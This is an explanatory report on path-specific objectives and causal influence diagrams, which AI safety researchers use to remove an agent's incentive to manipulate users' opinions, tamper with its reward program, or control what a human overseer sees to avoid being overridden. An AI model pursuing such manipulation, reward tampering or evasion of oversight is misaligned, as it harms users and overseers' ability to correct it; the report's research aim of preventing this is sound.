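# Path-specific objectives and causal influence diagrams: removing an agent's reason to use a harmful route

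## The problem and the causal models used to state it

A path-specific objective is a training objective that counts an artificial agent's effects on a goal only when they occur through causal routes its designers permit. The designers mark those routes on a graph called a causal influence diagram. Both tools come from AI safety research and address the same problem, which is that an agent that learns from reward will take any route that increases its reward, including routes nobody intended. A system that recommends articles can make its readers' tastes more predictable and so get more clicks than it would by serving their existing tastes. An agent that can edit the program that computes its reward can score well without doing its task.

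The training discussed here is mostly reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called the reward. A policy is a rule that determines which action the agent takes given what it can observe. The return is the sum of the rewards over a run. Most runs involve chance, so the expected return is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Training aims for the policy with the highest expected return, regardless of how the agent gets it.

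### Three rules for one narrow path

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) illustrates the problem with a toy example. An agent earns reward by reaching an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long route gets it there late, for a small reward. A short path along a river would get it there in time, but a person is standing on the path, and the agent can push them into the water. The policy with the highest expected return is to push the person into the water and take the short path.

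The designer could penalise barging. Farquhar and colleagues grant that this works in a world this small, because the designer can name the bad outcome and say how bad it is compared with melted ice cream. With a recommender, the designer would have to specify which tastes or political opinions a user ought to end up with, and may have no ranking of them or no right to enforce one. If the reward program itself is at risk, a penalty can also fail because the altered program may no longer contain it. Farquhar and colleagues use the term "delicate state" for parts of the world like these, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to damage by deliberate influence.

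A designer could instead forbid the agent from influencing where the person stands at all. This doesn't require ranking positions, but it rules out a lot. For example, the agent would break the rule if the person saw it coming and stepped aside. Rewarding the agent for keeping the person's position constant is similar but worse in one respect, because it gives the agent a reason to stop the person from walking home.

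Farquhar and colleagues want something different from both. They leave the agent free to affect the person and take away what it gains by doing so. In the sense that matters here, an agent has a reason to use the person when some of its expected return comes by way of where the person stands. Take that part out of the objective and barging becomes a wasted move, so the agent goes the long way. If the person slips into the river with no help from the agent, the agent takes the short path, because the path is now clear. (Whether it ought to fish the person out is another matter, and nothing in the objective covers it.)

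*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a test for whether an outcome was a reason for an agent's action or a side effect of it. Roughly, the agent intended the outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also been guaranteed to bring the outcome about. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If Bob were guaranteed the payout whatever he did, he would no longer want the fire, so the payout was a reason. Guaranteeing the loss of the car would not change how much he wants the fire, so that loss was a side effect. By the same test, the ice-cream agent barged to get a clear path, and the person's wet clothes were a side effect.

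Alice's car is also the case where the no-reason rule is weakest, since it burned even though Bob had no reason to destroy it. Removing an agent's reason to influence something protects that thing only if it is stable. Farquhar and colleagues call a delicate state stable if it is unlikely to be harmed by an agent that is not trying to influence it. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure in the right spots but survives fumbling and even being used as a mallet. They hypothesize that political beliefs may be fairly stable in this sense, since most people already live among influences pulling in many directions and can think for themselves.

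### A small causal model with numbers

This report has so far relied on the phrase "by way of where the person stands" without defining it exactly. Structural causal models, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed, give it an exact meaning. A structural causal model is a set of variables, each computed by a fixed function from its direct causes and an independent noise term. Only the noise terms are random, and their values determine all the other variables.

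Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, work with a recommender whose posts affect a user's opinion and whose clicks depend on the post and the opinion together. A version with four variables and invented numbers might go like this:

- Leaning. Of every ten users, two hold hardened opinions already, five are swayable and three are steady. Noise alone decides which kind a user is.
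- Post (P), which is 0 for an ordinary post and 1 for a polarising one. The system now in use sends polarising posts to swayable users and ordinary posts to everyone else.
- Opinion (O), which is 1 if the user ends up with a hardened opinion and 0 if not. It is always 1 for the already hardened and always 0 for the steady. For the swayable it equals P.
- Clicks (C), computed as 3 − P + 5O. A polarising post costs one click in its own right, because users like it a little less, and a hardened opinion brings five.

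Opinion and clicks have no noise of their own here, which keeps the arithmetic short.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value regardless of its usual causes. The intervention do(P = 1) replaces the function that picks the post with the constant 1 and leaves every other function unchanged. The result can differ from what one would observe without intervening. Under the current system, the users who receive a polarising post are all swayable, and they average 7 clicks. Under do(P = 1), all users receive the polarising post, including the steady ones it puts off, and the average is 5.5. Hammond, Everitt and colleagues point out in *Causality: A Brief Introduction* that nobody could work out the effect of an intervention from the observed frequencies alone. One has to know which way the arrows run to know which function to replace.

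A variable's potential response is the value it takes under an intervention. Let O(0) be a user's opinion under do(P = 0), and O(1) the same user's opinion under do(P = 1). For a swayable user, O(0) = 0 and O(1) = 1. Both values describe the same user with the same leaning, though at most one of the two situations will occur.

A nested potential response combines the two worlds. C(1, O(0)) is the number of clicks a user would give if they saw the polarising post while holding the opinion that the ordinary post would have left them with. To compute it for a swayable user, run the model with P = 0 and store the opinion, which is 0. Then run it again for the same user with P = 1, but with the stored opinion put in place of the one the model would produce. Clicks come to 3 − 1 + 0 = 2. The same procedure for every kind of user gives these figures:

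| Leaning | Users in ten | Clicks, ordinary post | Clicks, polarising post | Clicks, polarising post with opinion as under the ordinary post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already hardened | 2 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Swayable | 5 | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Steady | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | | 4.0 | 5.5 | 3.0 |

The polarising post gets more total clicks than the ordinary post, 5.5 to 4. If opinions are held where the ordinary post would have left them, the polarising post gets only 3 clicks to the ordinary post's 4. So in this model its only advantage comes from changing people's opinions, and an agent scored on the last column would have no reason to send it.

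The reverse nesting, C(0, O(1)), pairs the ordinary post with the opinion that the polarising post would have produced, and it averages 6.5 clicks. Relative to the ordinary post's average of 4, the route through opinion adds 2.5 clicks and the direct route subtracts 1, which gives the total gain of 1.5. The two effects sum exactly to the total only because the formula for clicks adds its terms. If post and opinion interact, the effects may not sum to the total.

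*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) uses nested quantities like these to define the effect that travels along chosen paths of a causal graph. Its example is a drug that gives some patients a headache. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may change how well the drug works. The manufacturer is considering removing this side effect and wants to know whether the drug would still be effective. To find out, it needs to switch off the arrow from drug to headache and leave all other headaches as they are. Setting everyone's headache to zero would also remove the headaches that have other causes, along with the aspirin people take for them. Similarly, in the recommender example, setting every opinion to 0 would erase the opinions of the two users in ten whose views had hardened before any post arrived, and the polarising post would average 2 clicks. C(1, O(0)) leaves those opinions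 as they were, and the average is 3.

Pearl also considers a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The drug does nothing for him if his aspirin is held at the amount he would take untreated, which is none, but it works if his aspirin is held at a full dose. Whether the drug has a direct effect can therefore depend entirely on the level at which the intermediate variable is held.

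### From the model to the diagram

So far the model has included a fixed rule for choosing posts. Strike out that rule, let an agent fill the gap, and mark clicks as the thing the agent maximises, and the model has become a decision problem. Its graph is a causal influence diagram, a directed graph without cycles whose nodes come in three kinds:

- decision nodes, usually squares, for the agent's choices (here, the post);
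- utility nodes, usually diamonds, for the quantities whose sum the agent maximises (clicks), with no arrows leading out of them;
- chance nodes, usually circles or rounded boxes, for everything else (leaning and opinion).

An arrow into a chance or utility node marks a direct cause. The recommender has four of these: leaning → opinion, post → opinion, post → clicks and opinion → clicks. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, often drawn as a dashed line, and marks something the agent can observe before it chooses. In the recommender, this is leaning → post. A policy is the missing function for the decision node. Once the agent has a policy, the diagram becomes an ordinary structural causal model, and interventions and nested potential responses work in it as before.

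Without the information link, the agent has to treat all users alike, and its best option is to send everyone a polarising post, which averages 5.5 clicks. With the link, it can send polarising posts only to the five swayable users, which raises the average to 6. The "system now in use" was following this same rule. A system that maximised clicks would arrive at it without anyone having decided to target the people whose minds could be changed.

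Influence diagrams predate this causal reading. Howard, Matheson and colleagues (2006) recall in *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective* that decision analysts first used them in 1973, to model political conflicts in the Persian Gulf and estimate the value of information that the US Defense Intelligence Agency was collecting. A conventional decision tree needs a separate branch for each scenario, and the region had too many scenarios for that to be practical. In *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, Howard and Matheson (2005) describe how influence diagrams then replaced trees more widely.

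The arrows in early influence diagrams did not have to stand for causes. In 2002 the statistician Philip Dawid described influence diagrams whose nodes carry functions like those in Pearl's causal models. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) formally combined influence diagrams with Pearl's models, and Everitt and colleagues developed the combination further. Decision analysts draw influence diagrams to help people choose well, whereas Everitt and colleagues draw them to predict what a trained system will choose. Researchers still apply the diagrams to new problems. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), for example, uses them to formalise the task of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

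### Changing the objective or checking the act

A designer can use these causal models in two ways. One is to shape the objective before training so that the agent gains nothing by using the forbidden route. Taylor (2016) described an early version in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, crediting the idea to Chris Olah. In Taylor's example, an AI maximises its reward signal while ignoring any effect that runs through the source code of the program computing the reward, so it gains nothing by rewriting that code. Farquhar and colleagues extended this to many time steps and restated it in terms of paths in a diagram. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats path-specific objectives as the standard construction for this purpose. The designer has to know the causal graph and identify the route to exclude, but does not have to specify which opinions are good.

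The other way is to leave the objective unchanged and examine individual acts, asking, for example, whether a push put someone in the river. This is a question about actual causes, the events that caused a particular outcome on a particular occasion, as opposed to general tendencies. A designer who can answer it in advance can install a shield, a check that replaces an act with a safe one if it fails the test. But someone must then define harm, which a path-specific objective was meant to avoid.

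The two approaches overlap. Ward and colleagues prove that when an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is also an actual cause of that outcome, at least in the agent's own model of the world. But an agent can also cause an outcome without intending it, as Bob did when his fire caused the loss of Alice's car. A check on his acts could have stopped him, while removing the car from his objective would have changed nothing, because the car was not on the causal path to the payout. Changing the objective probably works better against slow influence. If a recommender shifts somebody's opinion over thousands of posts, it may be hard to identify any one post as the cause, yet each can benefit the agent slightly through its effect on that opinion.

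A check on acts also needs more than a test for causation. Ward and colleagues describe a robotic surgeon operating on a patient who has a low chance of surviving the surgery and no chance without it. The patient dies, and the surgery is a cause of the death. A shield that blocked every act that causes a death would have blocked this surgery, which was the patient's only chance of survival.

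## Drawing the diagram and reading the agent's incentives from it

Designers start by drawing a causal influence diagram, whether they want to change the agent's objective or check its individual acts. They choose the variables, draw the arrows and mark the part of the world that the agent should have no reason to influence. They then use a test on the graph to find the variables that the agent could benefit from influencing. The test is easy because it only involves following arrows, and most mistakes happen earlier, when designers decide what to draw.

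### Variables and arrows

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a program that recommends how many calories a person should eat. The recommendation is the decision and the person's fitness is the utility. The right amount depends on how active the person is, which the program cannot measure, so it relies on the step count from a fitness tracker. The diagram has arrows from physical activity to both step count and fitness, an arrow from calorie intake to fitness, and an information link from step count to the decision.

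Physical activity has to be in the diagram, even though nobody records it, because step count and fitness are related only through it. Replacing it with an arrow straight from step count to fitness would be a mistake, since that arrow would imply that strapping the tracker to a dog makes the owner fitter.

The finished graph contains no numbers, so many different models fit it, including some in which a given arrow makes almost no difference.

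*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists three sources for a causal diagram: a template for a familiar class of problem, prior knowledge, or an algorithm that learns the structure from data. With AI systems, engineers have much of the prior knowledge without running experiments, because they know what the program takes as input and how they compute its reward. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, for instance, an AI system answers questions about the weather using three measurements, and its developers reward the answers they can check. They have no measurement of sunshine, so the reward cannot depend directly on whether the sun shone, and the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to utility.

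Arrows outside the machine are harder to draw. Farquhar and colleagues list graph discovery as a limitation of their method, because in real settings it is unclear how to divide reality into variables. For example, a user's opinion could be one variable or one per topic. Software can help with some of this work. *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) argues that AI agents can usefully prepare the data, suggest an algorithm and run it, but that the evidence about causes should come from the formal algorithm, not the agent. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) automates a later step. Given a causal graph and the variables that someone values in their own right, its algorithm adds a value node for each of these variables and draws arrows into that node from the variable and its direct effects. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), language-model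 agents draw diagrams of their own tasks and revise them as they work.

### Marking the delicate state

Farquhar and colleagues split the state of the world into a delicate part and a robust part. Of the two properties that make a state delicate, they call the difficulty of writing a reward for it subtlety and its vulnerability to deliberate influence manipulability. They give five reasons why a state might be subtle:

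- There may be no defensible ranking of its possible values, or it may be wrong to build one into a machine. A user's political views are an example.
- A ranking may exist but be too vague for anyone to trust the designers to write it down. A pupil's self-confidence might be like this for a tutoring program, since both too little and too much are bad and few people could say where the line falls.
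- The designers may be unable to enforce the reward they wrote, as when the agent can alter the reward program itself.
- The law may forbid the reward. A trading agent that earns reward for moving the market price of an asset may be committing market manipulation.
- The designers may prefer to keep roles separate. If a second agent relies on a measure of the first agent's performance, the first should not be working on the measure. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to asking judges to apply the law and ignore the political consequences.

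Only the first two reasons involve doubt about which outcomes are good. With the reward program or the asset price, the designer may know what the state should be and still be unable to use a reward to get it.

Leaving the delicate state out of the reward formula doesn't solve the problem, because the delicate and robust parts of the world affect each other. The ice-cream agent pushed the person into the river even though it earned nothing for moving anybody. Farquhar and colleagues draw a general diagram with four variables at each time step: the robust state S, the delicate state Z, the action A and the reward R. Each part of the state depends on the action and both parts of the state at the previous step. Even if the reward depends only on S, the route A₀ → Z₁ → S₂ → R₂ remains.

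Whether it is then safe to remove the incentive depends on how stable the state is. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish stability from manipulability by comparing safety with security in computing. If a website makes users type a repository's name before deleting it, they will rarely delete one by accident, but an intruder still can on purpose. A secret password would protect against both. Their method suits states that, like the repository with the typed confirmation, are unlikely to change by accident but easy to change deliberately. The graph can't show that a state is stable, and they describe stability as contingent, empirical and a matter of degree.

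"Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives" also calls the choice of what to mark as delicate a complicated ethical decision, and its recommender simulation shows why. The simulation treats users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty, meaning how often they come back, as robust, on the grounds that a service may fairly earn loyalty by being good. Someone worried about compulsive use would mark loyalty as delicate too. Both diagrams would show the same causal facts, but one designer would try to remove an incentive that the other regards as the purpose of the product.

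Marking a state as delicate also removes the agent's reason to protect it. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) considers a platform where politically motivated creators, not the recommender, are drawing users towards extremism. An agent with no reason to influence opinions has no reason to counter those creators. For designers who want the agent to counter them, Carey suggests penalising the distance between users' opinions and some baseline, which deliberately gives the agent a reason to control those opinions.

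### The instrumental control incentive

Suppose the diagram has a single decision D. Let U be the total utility, X some other variable, and o whatever the agent observes before it chooses. The nested potential response U(X(d)) is then the utility when the agent acts as its policy dictates, but with X at X(d), the value it would have had under d. Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive on X as holding when, for every optimal policy,

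E[U(X(d)) | o] ≠ E[U | o].

The published definition does not specify which d to use. The accompanying proof uses one that makes the two sides differ, so the condition probably means "for some d".

Everitt, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, give a more intuitive version. They imagine that the agent has two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through X and one that affects it in every other way. The agent has an incentive on X if the first copy affects its utility.

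Suppose a recommender can show one of two posts and gets a reward of 1 if the user clicks and 0 otherwise. Post A doesn't change the user's opinion, and the user clicks on it with probability 0.5. Post B changes the user's opinion, and the user then clicks on it with probability 0.8. If the user's opinion had not changed, they would have clicked on B with probability 0.3.

The only optimal policy is to show B, so the right-hand side of the definition is 0.8. For the left-hand side, we can choose d = A. The agent still shows B, but the user's opinion stays unshifted, as it would after seeing A, so the expected utility is 0.3. The two sides differ, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive on opinion. With d = B both sides would be 0.8, which is why the comparison needs an alternative action. If the opinion stayed unshifted, A would score 0.5 and B only 0.3. B is optimal because shifting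 the opinion adds 0.5 to its score.

Suppose instead that users with unshifted opinions would click on B with probability 0.6. The two sides are then 0.6 and 0.8, so the incentive is still there. But the agent would now show B even if it had no effect on anyone's opinion, because 0.6 is higher than A's 0.5. An agent can therefore have an incentive on a variable without that being the reason for its choice, which is one way this concept differs from intention. If the probability is 0.9, the shift in opinion reduces clicks, but the agent still has an incentive because the definition only requires the two sides to differ.

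Adding a third post causes a more serious problem. Suppose that post C doesn't change opinions and that all users click on it with probability 0.8, whatever their opinions. Always showing C is now optimal too, and under that policy both sides equal 0.8 for any d. The definition requires a difference under every optimal policy, so the incentive disappears. But showing B is still optimal, and training could produce that policy. The lack of an incentive here means only that the agent could do equally well without shifting anyone's opinion.

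### What a path proves

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through X. In the recommender, post → opinion → clicks is such a path, so the diagram admits an incentive on opinion. It also admits one on clicks, at the end of the path, which is harmless because the agent's purpose is to get clicks. It admits none on the user's original leaning, because no arrow leads from the post to it.

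A missing path rules out an incentive. If no path runs from the decision through X to utility, then either the decision has no effect on X or X has no effect on utility. In the first case, X takes the same value under d as it would have otherwise, so setting it to X(d) changes nothing. In the second case, X may change, but utility does not depend on it. Either way, utility is the same for every setting of the noise, so the averages are the same too. This argument works for any policy, optimal or not, so the problem with post C can't arise when the path is missing.

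For the other direction, Everitt and colleagues construct a model for any diagram with such a path. The agent chooses 0 or 1, each later variable on the path copies the one before it, and everything else stays at 0. Utility then equals the agent's choice, so the optimal choice is 1. If X instead takes the value it would have had if the agent had chosen 0, utility drops to 0. Every diagram with such a path therefore fits at least one model in which the incentive exists, so no test based on the graph alone could correctly rule out the incentive in more diagrams than this one.

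But the designer's system may not be that model. It could have the same graph and no incentive, like the recommender with post C. A path therefore shows only that an incentive is possible, although a missing path does prove that there is none. Carey notes that nobody has established how often the incentive is present when the graph permits it. He suggests that it might be possible to prove it is nearly always present, just as an earlier result proves that connected variables are nearly always statistically dependent.

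The test also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is. A shift in opinion worth half a click looks the same on the graph as one worth a thousandth of a click. Carey thinks the test is most useful to people who know what causes what but not how strongly. A designer with abundant experimental data might be able to compute the relevant safety properties directly, without the graph.

### Value of control and response incentives

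Similar tests on the same diagram identify value of control and response incentives. A variable has value of control if the agent would do better if it could set the variable, whether or not it can. A variable has a response incentive if, under every optimal policy, intervening on it would change the agent's decision in at least some circumstances. In an example from Everitt and colleagues at the Working Group, Mr Jones is deciding whether to water his lawn. He would benefit from controlling the weather but can't, so the weather has value of control but no instrumental control incentive. His best policy responds to the weather through the forecast, but doesn't need to respond to whether the newspaper arrived.

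The table applies the three tests to the recommender model with hardened, swayable and steady users, in the version where the agent can observe each user's leaning. Before applying the first two tests, the designer deletes any information link that carries nothing useful, like the one from the newspaper to Mr Jones.

| Concept | Path required | User's original leaning | User's resulting opinion |
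|---|---|---|---|
| Value of control | From the variable to utility | Yes | Yes |
| Response incentive | From the variable to the decision | Yes | No |
| Instrumental control incentive | From the decision through the variable to utility | No | Yes |

In that model, the agent averaged 6 clicks when it could see users' leanings. If it could also choose those leanings, it would have everyone start out hardened, send them all ordinary posts and average 8. It has no instrumental control incentive on leaning only because its posts come too late to affect it. If the platform later let the system choose which people to recruit, the diagram would gain an arrow from a decision to leaning, and an instrumental control incentive could appear with no change to the reward. Designers therefore seem to have good reason to check value of control as well, especially for systems likely to get new abilities.

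Response incentives can be good or bad. Designers want a system to respond to its shutdown button, and they usually don't want a hiring program to respond to an applicant's gender.

### Diagrams that pass the test wrongly

These proofs all assume that the diagram is correct. Everitt and colleagues show in an appendix to *Agent Incentives* that a diagram can match the observed data perfectly and still lack the arrow that matters. Suppose someone tries every policy on the two-post recommender over a year. They see unshifted opinions and a click rate of 0.5 after post A, and shifted opinions and a click rate of 0.8 after post B. A diagram with arrows from post to opinion and from post to clicks, but none from opinion to clicks, fits all these observations. It passes the test because it has no path through opinion to clicks.

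The mistake would be visible in the click rate for post B among people whose opinions have not shifted, which is 0.3. The data include no such people, because B always shifts opinions. To find the missing arrow, someone would have to change the post while keeping opinions fixed, or know enough about users to guess that opinions affect clicks.

Leaving out a variable can also make the diagram misleading. Suppose posts change what a user's friends share, which then changes the user's opinion. The designer can safely leave out the friends if an arrow runs from post to opinion instead. But a designer who asks whether posts change opinions directly might correctly answer no and draw no arrow, so the diagram would omit the influence through friends. If the diagram omits a delicate state entirely, the designer can't learn anything about that state from the test.

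The literature itself contains a subtler mistake. Everitt and colleagues proposed a safer recommender that earns reward for clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original opinions, instead of for real clicks. In the diagram, the post still affects the user's later opinion, but no arrow leads from that later opinion to the utility, so the test finds no incentive. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) points out that whether the agent has an incentive depends on where the click model came from, which the diagram does not show.

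Suppose the engineers fitted the click model to records of past users. Those users clicked on post B with probability 0.8 because B had shifted their opinions. The model therefore predicts 0.8 for B and 0.5 for A, so the agent keeps showing B and shifting opinions. A model that predicted the clicks of users with their original opinions would predict 0.3 for B, and the agent would switch to A.

Everitt and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They warned that the prediction must not include the effect of earlier posts on the user's opinion, and suggested training the model on how many clicks each post would receive if the system offered it on its own. That deals with earlier posts, but it would not help with a post like B, which changes the user's opinion before they decide whether to click.

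Carey describes a similar failure, crediting the example to Paul Christiano. A Q-learner is a reinforcement learning agent that learns to estimate the expected reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. The natural diagram goes from action to next state to reward, and it admits an incentive on the next state. But a designer could also diagram the same physical system by treating the part that picks actions as the agent and the estimate as its utility. The estimate depends only on the current state and the action, so the next state is no longer on any path to utility, and the incentive disappears.

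In both examples the utility node contains something the system learned from data. If the world worked differently, the click model and the reward estimates would have been different, and so would the agent's behaviour. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the graphical test is trustworthy only when no rule in the model except the agent's decision rule adapts to changes in the others. A designer who finds a learned quantity in the utility node should check what data it was learned from and whether the delicate state affected those data.

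### From one decision to many

The theorem covers diagrams with one decision, but most agents act many times. Everitt and colleagues at the Working Group describe two ways of adapting it. One is to treat the agent's whole policy as a single decision, made once at the start. This works when there is only one agent, but the designer can no longer tell which action an incentive belongs to. The other is to examine one decision at a time while holding the policy for the others fixed. Farquhar and colleagues do this by filling in the actions the agent currently expects to take later.

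With the second method, whether the agent has an incentive can depend on which policy the designer fills in. In Carey's example, a combination lock has two dials that must both be set to 9. An agent that sets the first dial correctly has an incentive to control the second, but if it sets the first to 8, the second makes no difference and it has no such incentive. So the incentive is present at the second decision under every optimal policy, but not under every policy, and a half-trained agent might show no sign of it.

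Carey proves a result that gets around this when the aim is to rule incentives out. The designer turns every decision except one into a chance node and applies the single-decision test. If there is no path, the agent has no instrumental control incentive at the remaining decision, whatever policies it follows at the others. The information links into the converted decisions count as ordinary causal links, so a path can run through the agent's own later actions. For example, an agent's first message is on a path to the user's opinion if it changes what the agent observes, which changes its second message, which changes the opinion. The designer has to repeat the test for every decision.

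Incentives are harder to read from a diagram when other agents are involved, because those agents may adapt to a policy in ways that the arrows do not show. Koller and Milch introduced influence diagrams for several agents, and *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) places itself in the work that followed. But Carey leaves a full analysis of incentives in such diagrams to future work. Kenton and colleagues face the same gap with actor-critic systems, in which one component rates actions and another follows its ratings. They argue that the correct detailed diagram has two agents, so the single-agent test does not apply to it. A coarser diagram that treats the system as one agent is also accurate and shows the expected incentives on the state and the reward.

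### Finding the agents by experiment

Kenton and colleagues also tried to reduce the guesswork in drawing the diagram. They propose that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. They illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right finds the cheese with probability 0.7 and going left with probability 0.3, so the mouse goes right. If the experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left instead, a mouse that has had time to learn this goes left. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent under this definition, because it would not change shape if someone widened the pipe.

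Most trained policies are more like the rock, since they stay fixed after training. Kenton and colleagues therefore consider the policy together with the training process that produced it, because retraining in a different world would produce a different policy.

In their method, the experimenter alters the rule governing one variable at a time, holds the other rules fixed and records which rules respond. A variable is a decision if its rule responds to changes elsewhere but stops responding once the variable has no effect on anything. A variable is a utility if the decision rule still responds to changes in it after the experimenter has cut off its effects on everything else. In the mouse example, this identifies the cheese as the utility and the mouse's position as only a means to it.

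Kenton and colleagues prove that the method recovers the correct diagram, but only under the demanding assumptions that the agent responds optimally to every change and that the experimenter can make each variable depend on its causes in any way. Nobody has that much control over the users of a live platform, though it may be feasible in a simulation.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), a successor to this work, finds further problems with the earlier method. The method does not define what counts as a rule that the experimenter can change, and whether a causal model contains an agent can depend on whether someone has written those rules in as variables. The paper also describes the method as theoretical rather than practical, and replaces it with a definition that needs only an ordinary causal model.

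So designers probably won't be able to use the discovery methods to draw their diagrams any time soon. They have less need of them anyway, because the people who built a system usually know which part makes the decisions and what they reward it for. Designers can still use the experiment behind the method to check a finished diagram, by asking whether the system would behave differently if users reacted differently to what it shows them and the engineers retrained it. The two-post recommender would, because if post B stopped shifting opinions, its click rate would fall to 0.3 and the retrained system would show A. A designer who gives that answer but whose diagram has no path through opinion should look for the missing arrow.

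## Writing an objective that leaves out the forbidden route

When the diagram shows a path from the agent's decision through the delicate state to the reward, the designer needs a score that ignores any effect an action has on the reward through that path. Pearl's definition of a path-specific effect gives a way to calculate this score, and Farquhar and colleagues turned it into an objective an agent can maximise.

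### Path-specific effects

Storing a variable's value from one run and inserting it into another, as with the opinions of the recommender's users, doesn't work when the variable lies on both a permitted path and a forbidden one. In Pearl's example, X affects Z and W, Z affects W and Y, and W affects Y, so there are three routes from X to Y: X → Z → Y, X → W → Y and X → Z → W → Y. Someone who wants only the effect along the longest route can't hold Z or W constant, because that effect passes through both.

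Pearl therefore switches off arrows instead of fixing variables. He picks a reference value x̄ for X and a new value x, then recomputes every variable in causal order. A variable receives the new value of its cause along each permitted arrow, and the value the cause would have had under x̄ along every other arrow.

As an invented example, let Z = X, W = 2Z + X and Y = 4Z + W, and change X from its reference value of 0 to 1. Z becomes 1. W is computed from the new Z but the old X, so it is 2. Y is computed from the new W but the old Z, so it is also 2. Y was 0 when X was 0, so the effect along the longest route is 2. The calculation uses two values of Z, 1 when computing W and 0 when computing Y.

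To put this in symbols, let G′ be the set of permitted arrows. For a variable V with function f, let p stand for the causes that reach V along arrows in G′, q for its other causes and ε for the noise. The modified model computes V as

V = f(p, q(x̄), ε),

where q(x̄) is what those other causes would have been under do(X = x̄) with the same noise. If Y′(x) is the value of Y that this modified model gives for X = x, the path-specific effect of x on Y is

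Y′(x) − Y(x̄).

Pearl calls this the natural direct effect when there is one intermediate variable and only the direct arrow is permitted. For the polarising post, it was 3 − 4 = −1 click.

Medical statisticians used this kind of quantity to choose actions before AI safety researchers took it up. In *Estimation of Personalized Effects Associated With Causal Pathways*, Nabi, Kanki and Shpitser (2018) consider HIV drugs that work well chemically but are toxic enough that patients skip doses. They look for a rule that picks a drug based on a patient's characteristics and maximises the expected outcome through the drug's chemical effect alone, with adherence set to what it would have been on an easily tolerated reference drug. They illustrate their methods on data from patients in Nigeria.

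Nabi and colleagues also illustrate a switched-off arrow with the example of smoking, which exposes a person to both smoke and nicotine. The two normally arrive together, but a nicotine patch delivers nicotine without the smoke. A path-specific effect likewise treats an action as if it had a separable component for each arrow that leaves it.

### The objective and Proposition 1

An agent's action can affect the delicate state many steps later, and the action's value depends on what the agent does next. Farquhar and colleagues therefore define the path-specific objective for one action at a time, given a set of permitted arrows G′, a baseline action ā and a policy π that the agent expects to follow afterwards. The objective for a candidate action a is the path-specific effect of a on the return, relative to ā, along the arrows in G′.

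In their general diagram, which has a robust state S and a delicate state Z, they delete every arrow into Z from an action or from S, starting at the current time step. They delete the arrows from S because the agent could otherwise affect Z by changing S first. They keep the arrows out of Z, so the delicate state still affects the rest of the world and the reward, and the agent still has to work around it.

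Their Proposition 1 states that with these arrows deleted, the objective equals

U(a, Z(ā))

up to a constant. This is the return from taking action a when the delicate state follows the course it would have followed under the baseline action. The derivation is short. In the modified model no live arrow carries the action's influence to Z, so every variable that depends on Z receives its baseline value, and everything else responds to a in the usual way. The definition also subtracts the return under ā, but that number is the same for all candidate actions and can't change which of them is best.

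With a simulator, the designer can compute the score directly:

1. Draw the noise, run the model with ā followed by π, and record the delicate state at every step.
2. Run it again with the same noise and with a in place of ā, but overwrite the delicate state with the recording, including wherever π observes it.
3. Add up the rewards, repeat for many draws of the noise and take the average.

The recording can also come from a whole baseline policy or a fixed value. Without a simulator, it may be impossible to estimate the score.

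The agent has no instrumental control incentive on Z under this objective, because the modified diagram contains no path from the action to Z. The definition gives the same result, because Z follows the recording whatever the agent does, so setting Z to its value under another action changes nothing. Everitt and colleagues note that such an incentive corresponds to what Pearl calls a natural indirect effect, the part of an effect that travels through the intermediate variable. The objective leaves out this part. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a path runs from its decision through that outcome to utility, so an agent that is optimal for the modified model also doesn't act in order to change the delicate state.

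Changing the agent's objective does not change its environment. The person on the path can still end up in the river, and the original reward would still be higher if they did. Farquhar and colleagues read the agent's incentives from the modified diagram because the agent maximises the return in that model. The guarantee therefore depends on training producing an agent that maximises the modified return. An agent that learned to pursue the original return would still have an incentive to use the forbidden route.

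Side effects on Z remain possible. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives the example of an objective that rewards a policy only for being random. Under the usual definition of an incentive to influence, any effect the best policy has on people's preferences would count as an accidental side effect, so the paper adopts a broader definition that covers such cases.

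A further problem arises when the designer objects to some ways of influencing a variable and welcomes others. *The Veto Variable* discusses a human overseer who decides whether to override an agent based on what they observe. The agent can avoid being overridden by behaving well and letting the overseer see it, or by controlling what the overseer sees. Both routes run through the overseer's observations, so the graphical test flags both. Deleting every arrow into those observations, as Proposition 1 does with Z, would also remove the credit for honest conduct. Pearl's definition allows the designer to exclude manipulative influence alone, but only if they can draw it as a separate arrow from honest influence.

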